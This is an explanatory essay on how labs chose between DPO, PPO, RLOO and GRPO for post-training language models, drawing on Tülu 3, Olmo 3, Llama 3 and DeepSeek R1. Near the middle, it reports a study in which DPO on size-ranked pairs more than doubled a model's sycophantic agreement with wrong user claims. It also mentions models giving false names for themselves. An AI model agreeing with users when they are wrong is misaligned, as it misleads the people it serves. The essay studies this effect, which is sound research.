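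Preference tuning was still expensive for Meta with DPO. In Interconnects' *frontier model post training*, Lambert estimated, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent at least 10 to 20 million dollars on preference data. He also quoted a member of the Llama 3 team, who said that the simple loop had performed best and was easier to reproduce, and that people working on coding or mathematics could each add their data without waiting for the others. Being able to work separately matters much more to a large company than to a hobbyist.

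Nvidia and Apple also described their methods that summer. Nvidia trained Nemotron 340B with a version of DPO that uses a reward model's scores, while Apple used its own online reinforcement learning method. Lambert advised against reading much into these choices. He thought the teams had mostly chosen what was simple, because they were new and still building their systems.

### Closed laboratories and hosted services

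OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about how they train their main models for their choices to count as evidence for either method. They may use DPO somewhere, or may have tried it and dropped it.

In December 2024 OpenAI added DPO to the fine-tuning service it sells to developers. Customers upload preference pairs and OpenAI runs the training, so they need neither GPUs nor a training library. This is easier than using TRL, although customers can tune only the models OpenAI offers and have less control over the method. OpenAI evidently expected some demand for DPO, but offering it to customers doesn't show how OpenAI trains its own models.

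Tinker, another hosted service, provides only low-level building blocks and no finished DPO trainer, according to Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison of training tools. Customers who want DPO there have to write the loss themselves, which makes the short code useful again.

### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

AI2 had its own training code and, after the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, more experience with tuned PPO than most open groups. In November 2024 it published *TÜLU 3*, a recipe that trains Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer instead of a reward model. AI2 reported that the resulting models surpassed Meta's chat versions of Llama 3.1, as well as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

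AI2 applied the same recipe to its own model family, OLMo 2, and a year later to Olmo 3. For the version that reasons at length before answering, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports gains at each of the three stages. It says that DPO improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could and prepared it for reinforcement learning. For the version that answers directly, AI2 also used DPO to teach brevity, and the later reinforcement learning improved the model while keeping its answers brief.

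AI2 chose DPO but kept using reinforcement learning. DPO handled general preferences, which no program can check, and RLVR handled mathematics, code and exact instructions. Two slides in *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) suggest that such a stage is hard to judge in isolation. In one case, the SFT model with the lower score was much better after DPO than the one with the higher score. Apple's team had also noticed that its best SFT model didn't lead to the best final model.

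### Learning from two weak answers

Good preference data usually requires strong models. For Tülu 3, AI2 used a pool of models with up to 72 billion parameters to answer 271,000 prompts, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) examines whether DPO needs strong answers.

Suppose a model already gives good career advice. A small model answers a career prompt with three vague but sensible steps, and an even smaller one answers with platitudes. SFT on the vague steps would make the good model's advice worse. DPO trains it to prefer the vague steps to the platitudes, which may teach it to give more practical advice. If it improves in that direction from its starting point, it can end up better than either small model. Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two answers the delta.

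They first removed every UltraFeedback response from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The gains from DPO are small, and 0.6 points is about the difference between two of Ivison's PPO runs with the same set-up. The difference between DPO and SFT is much larger, because SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8B model's score by 7.8 points.

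A simpler experiment shows the direction of learning more clearly. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 bold headings per response, and Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
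| DPO, both responses with three headings | 6.1 |

No preferred response in the training pairs had more than three headings, but the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. This is strong evidence that DPO can push a model beyond its examples. It is also a warning, because nothing in the pairs indicated how many headings were enough.

To test whether quality works the same way as headings, Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the preference, the score fell to 63.2, and when they used SFT on the model's own answers instead, it fell to 62.7. The gain from DPO is tiny, but the model had no answers better than its own to learn from.

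In the practical test, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B solved 76.0% of the problems in GSM8K, the school mathematics test. A 3B Llama model solved 75.7% and a 1B model 44.4%. SFT on the 3B model's responses lowered the Tülu model's score to 70.3%, while DPO on pairs in which the 3B model's response was marked as better than the 1B model's raised it to 81.5%.

Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3's performance across 11 benchmarks using preference pairs from two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original compute.

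This result is partly about ease, since it removes most of the cost of preference data. But DPO also improved models with data that made them worse under SFT, so it did something that SFT, the simplest alternative, couldn't. These experiments don't compare DPO with PPO, and a reward model trained on the same pairs might have learned the same difference.

### What comes along with the delta

For Olmo 3's reasoning version, AI2 used a much wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert gives the example of preferring answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter one. The team also changed how it used GPT as a judge, making sure the pool included weak models and rejecting the worst answer instead of a random one as in Zephyr's recipe.

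*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a DPO stage that used 125,000 pairs chosen by model size, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 longer conversations. It reports that sycophantic agreement (going along with what a user says, even when it is wrong) more than doubled in the 7B model after DPO, and that later reinforcement learning didn't remove it. A model trained on only the GPT-judged pairs was less sycophantic than one trained on only the pairs chosen by size.

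As with the headings, the model learned from whatever differed between the two answers in each pair. A larger model gives better answers than a smaller one, but it may also differ in tone, length or readiness to agree, and a rule based on size can't separate quality from these other differences. Geng and Lambert list other surprises from the project, including models that gave their own name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and a benchmark average would have hidden most of these problems.

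### Other models of 2025

Lambert's lecture describes several other recipes in one line each. Hugging Face used DPO on reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out an answer) in SmolLM3, a small model from July 2025. According to Geng and Lambert, Hugging Face arrived at preference data similar to Olmo 3's. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a length-normalised form of DPO, using data somewhere between a fixed file and responses generated fresh at every step. For Nemotron 3, Lambert describes a single offline stage that combined DPO with a second loss.

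| Model | Date | Offline preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | DPO at the end of each of six rounds |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO between SFT and RLVR |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | DPO after SFT |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | DPO before a final round of RLVR |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO between SFT and RLVR |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | DPO combined with another loss |

Lambert doesn't say how much DPO added to SmolLM3, LFM2 or Nemotron 3, so these three show only that capable teams still thought DPO worth including. Nemotron 3 is also a family of models with different recipes. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked with Lambert on Olmo 3, says Nemotron 3 Super went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, with a traditional RLHF stage at the end.

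LFM2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 all use DPO before reinforcement learning. By 2025 their developers were using both methods for different jobs, so "DPO or PPO" describes their choice less usefully than it described the one TRL's users faced in 2023.

### RLOO, a simpler online method

If PPO's difficulty was the main obstacle to online training, an easier online method should have attracted people away from DPO. TRL offered one in June 2024. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the average score of the others:

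$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses. The other responses replace PPO's value model, so the developer doesn't have to train one.

There are few signs that people widely adopted RLOO. Apple's method used the same leave-one-out idea, which Lambert traces to work at Cohere, but Apple had its own software and didn't need TRL's trainer. In Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison of nine tools, three offered RLOO. Interconnects' written summary of the main recipes from 2022 to 2026 doesn't mention it.

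RLOO's place among TRL's stable trainers also doesn't show that many people use it. Hugging Face says that large parts of its code match the GRPO trainer's almost line for line, so maintaining it takes little extra work. RLOO was easier to run than PPO and came with a ready-made trainer, but like other online methods, it remained harder to run than DPO. It also lacked a famous model that would make people want to try it.

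### How GRPO scores a group

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It is very close to RLOO. The model again writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the advantage of each is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and a program gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong one 0. If one answer is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 divided by 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable.

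| Correct answers out of four | RLOO: correct | RLOO: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

Within each row, GRPO's advantages are just RLOO's multiplied by a constant. The constant is 1.5 when half the answers are correct and about 1.73 in the rows with one or three correct, so GRPO puts relatively more weight on problems that the model usually fails or usually solves. When all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, neither method learns anything from the problem. (In GRPO's case the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid an error.)

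GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and can keep its KL penalty, but it drops the value model, which PPO uses to estimate how much each part of a response contributed to the reward. GRPO instead gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, GRPO makes the detour more probable too, and relies on many other samples to correct this.

By the earlier estimate for a 7B model, full PPO needs 252 gigabytes of memory. GRPO with a checking program instead of a reward model needs 126, the same as DPO, or 112 without the KL penalty. But GRPO still has to generate text. *Paper Index*, a page of Hugging Face's TRL documentation, lists DeepSeek's later settings as 16 responses per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, so a single question can require more than half a million tokens.

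### Why GRPO spread in 2025

GRPO spread after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, and its developers had relied mainly on large-scale reinforcement learning. TRL and other libraries added GRPO around that time. By March 2026, six of the nine tools in Hugging Face's comparison offered GRPO or a similar method, while five offered DPO. Three of those six (veRL, PRIME-RL and PipelineRL) had no preference tuning method.

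The delay suggests that visible results mattered. GRPO was no harder to understand in February 2024 than a year later, and anyone could have written a trainer for it. But by the later date, people had seen what the method could do in a famous model. They adopted it even though it takes far more compute to run than DPO, so convenience alone is unlikely to explain their choice.

Yet simplicity probably affected which online method they chose. AI2 had a working PPO system and used it for the RLVR stage of the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models, but it switched to GRPO for the 32B version, dated March 2025. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) mentions that this removed the need for a reward model. AI2 had already shown in Tülu 3 that reinforcement learning with checkable answers worked, and R1 gave it no obvious reason to think PPO would fail. GRPO was attractive because it was simpler and had just produced an excellent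 model.

TRL also made GRPO easier to use than its PPO trainer had been in 2023. The user supplies a function that scores responses, for example by comparing them with the right answer, and the trainer generates the responses. The GRPO trainer arrived at about the same time as R1, so we can't tell from the dates how much each contributed to the adoption of GRPO among TRL's users. AI2's switch is more informative because AI2 didn't depend on TRL to provide a trainer.

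R1 doesn't show that GRPO's formula was the best available. DeepSeek changed several things together, including the scale of training and the use of checkable answers. The *Paper Index* already lists many modifications of GRPO, much as TRL lists modifications of DPO. It also describes a paper in which a plain PPO loss without a value model, plus two small adjustments, consistently beat GRPO. R1's success is therefore good evidence for large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but much weaker evidence for GRPO over RLOO, which had no famous model behind it.

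SFT on R1's outputs was an even easier option for small models, and DeepSeek found that it improved them more than running reinforcement learning on them from scratch. Many developers could therefore benefit from R1 without using GRPO themselves.

### Is DPO only good enough?

DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes after R1, according to Timbers. DeepSeek's V3.2 (December 2025) started from six specialist models trained with reinforcement learning, and its V4 (April 2026) started from more than ten. DeepSeek combined V4's specialists by having a general model write its own responses and training it to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities. Xiaomi and Nvidia have used the same approach. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 rely on SFT and stages of reinforcement learning. Interconnects' summary lists no DPO stage for any of these models,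 but it gives each recipe only a few lines and could have left out a minor stage.

Lambert concludes that DPO is "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He says most large laboratories have the engineers to use a method with higher peak performance. He worked on Zephyr, Tülu and Olmo, so he had no obvious reason to be unfair to DPO.

Lambert's hypothesis, which is plausible, is that DPO corrects flaws left by SFT on other models' outputs. Much of Olmo 3's SFT data consists of outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek models, which look very different from what AI2's base model would write. A laboratory that generates its SFT data with its own models would have fewer of these flaws to correct, so it would gain less from DPO.

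Timbers is less sure that the laboratories had good reasons to drop DPO, and suspects that some of these changes followed fashion more than rigorous tests. He points to RLHF, which had also gone out of fashion, but Nvidia saw what he calls "pretty massive gains" from the RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super. This result supports preference tuning in general, but it doesn't show that DPO would have done as well.

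Meta tried both methods for Llama 3 and said that DPO gave better results, which is direct evidence against Lambert's view. But Meta published no scores, and it made the choice before R1. Some newer evidence comes from Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while Qwen 3 32B scored 70.9%. Qwen's model did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 90.2% to 83.3%. A recipe with a DPO stage can evidently compete at that size, but because reinforcement learning followed DPO, the scores don't show how much either contributed.

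Model size and staffing also complicate the comparison. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek's recipe would have been useful for models as small as Olmo, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. He also says that AI2 kept its three simple stages partly because it had too few people to manage anything more complicated. A large laboratory can give each specialist model to a separate team, which lets many people work at once, as Meta's simple loop did in 2024. The way these laboratories divide their work may therefore explain DPO's absence from the largest models as much as any limit of the method does.
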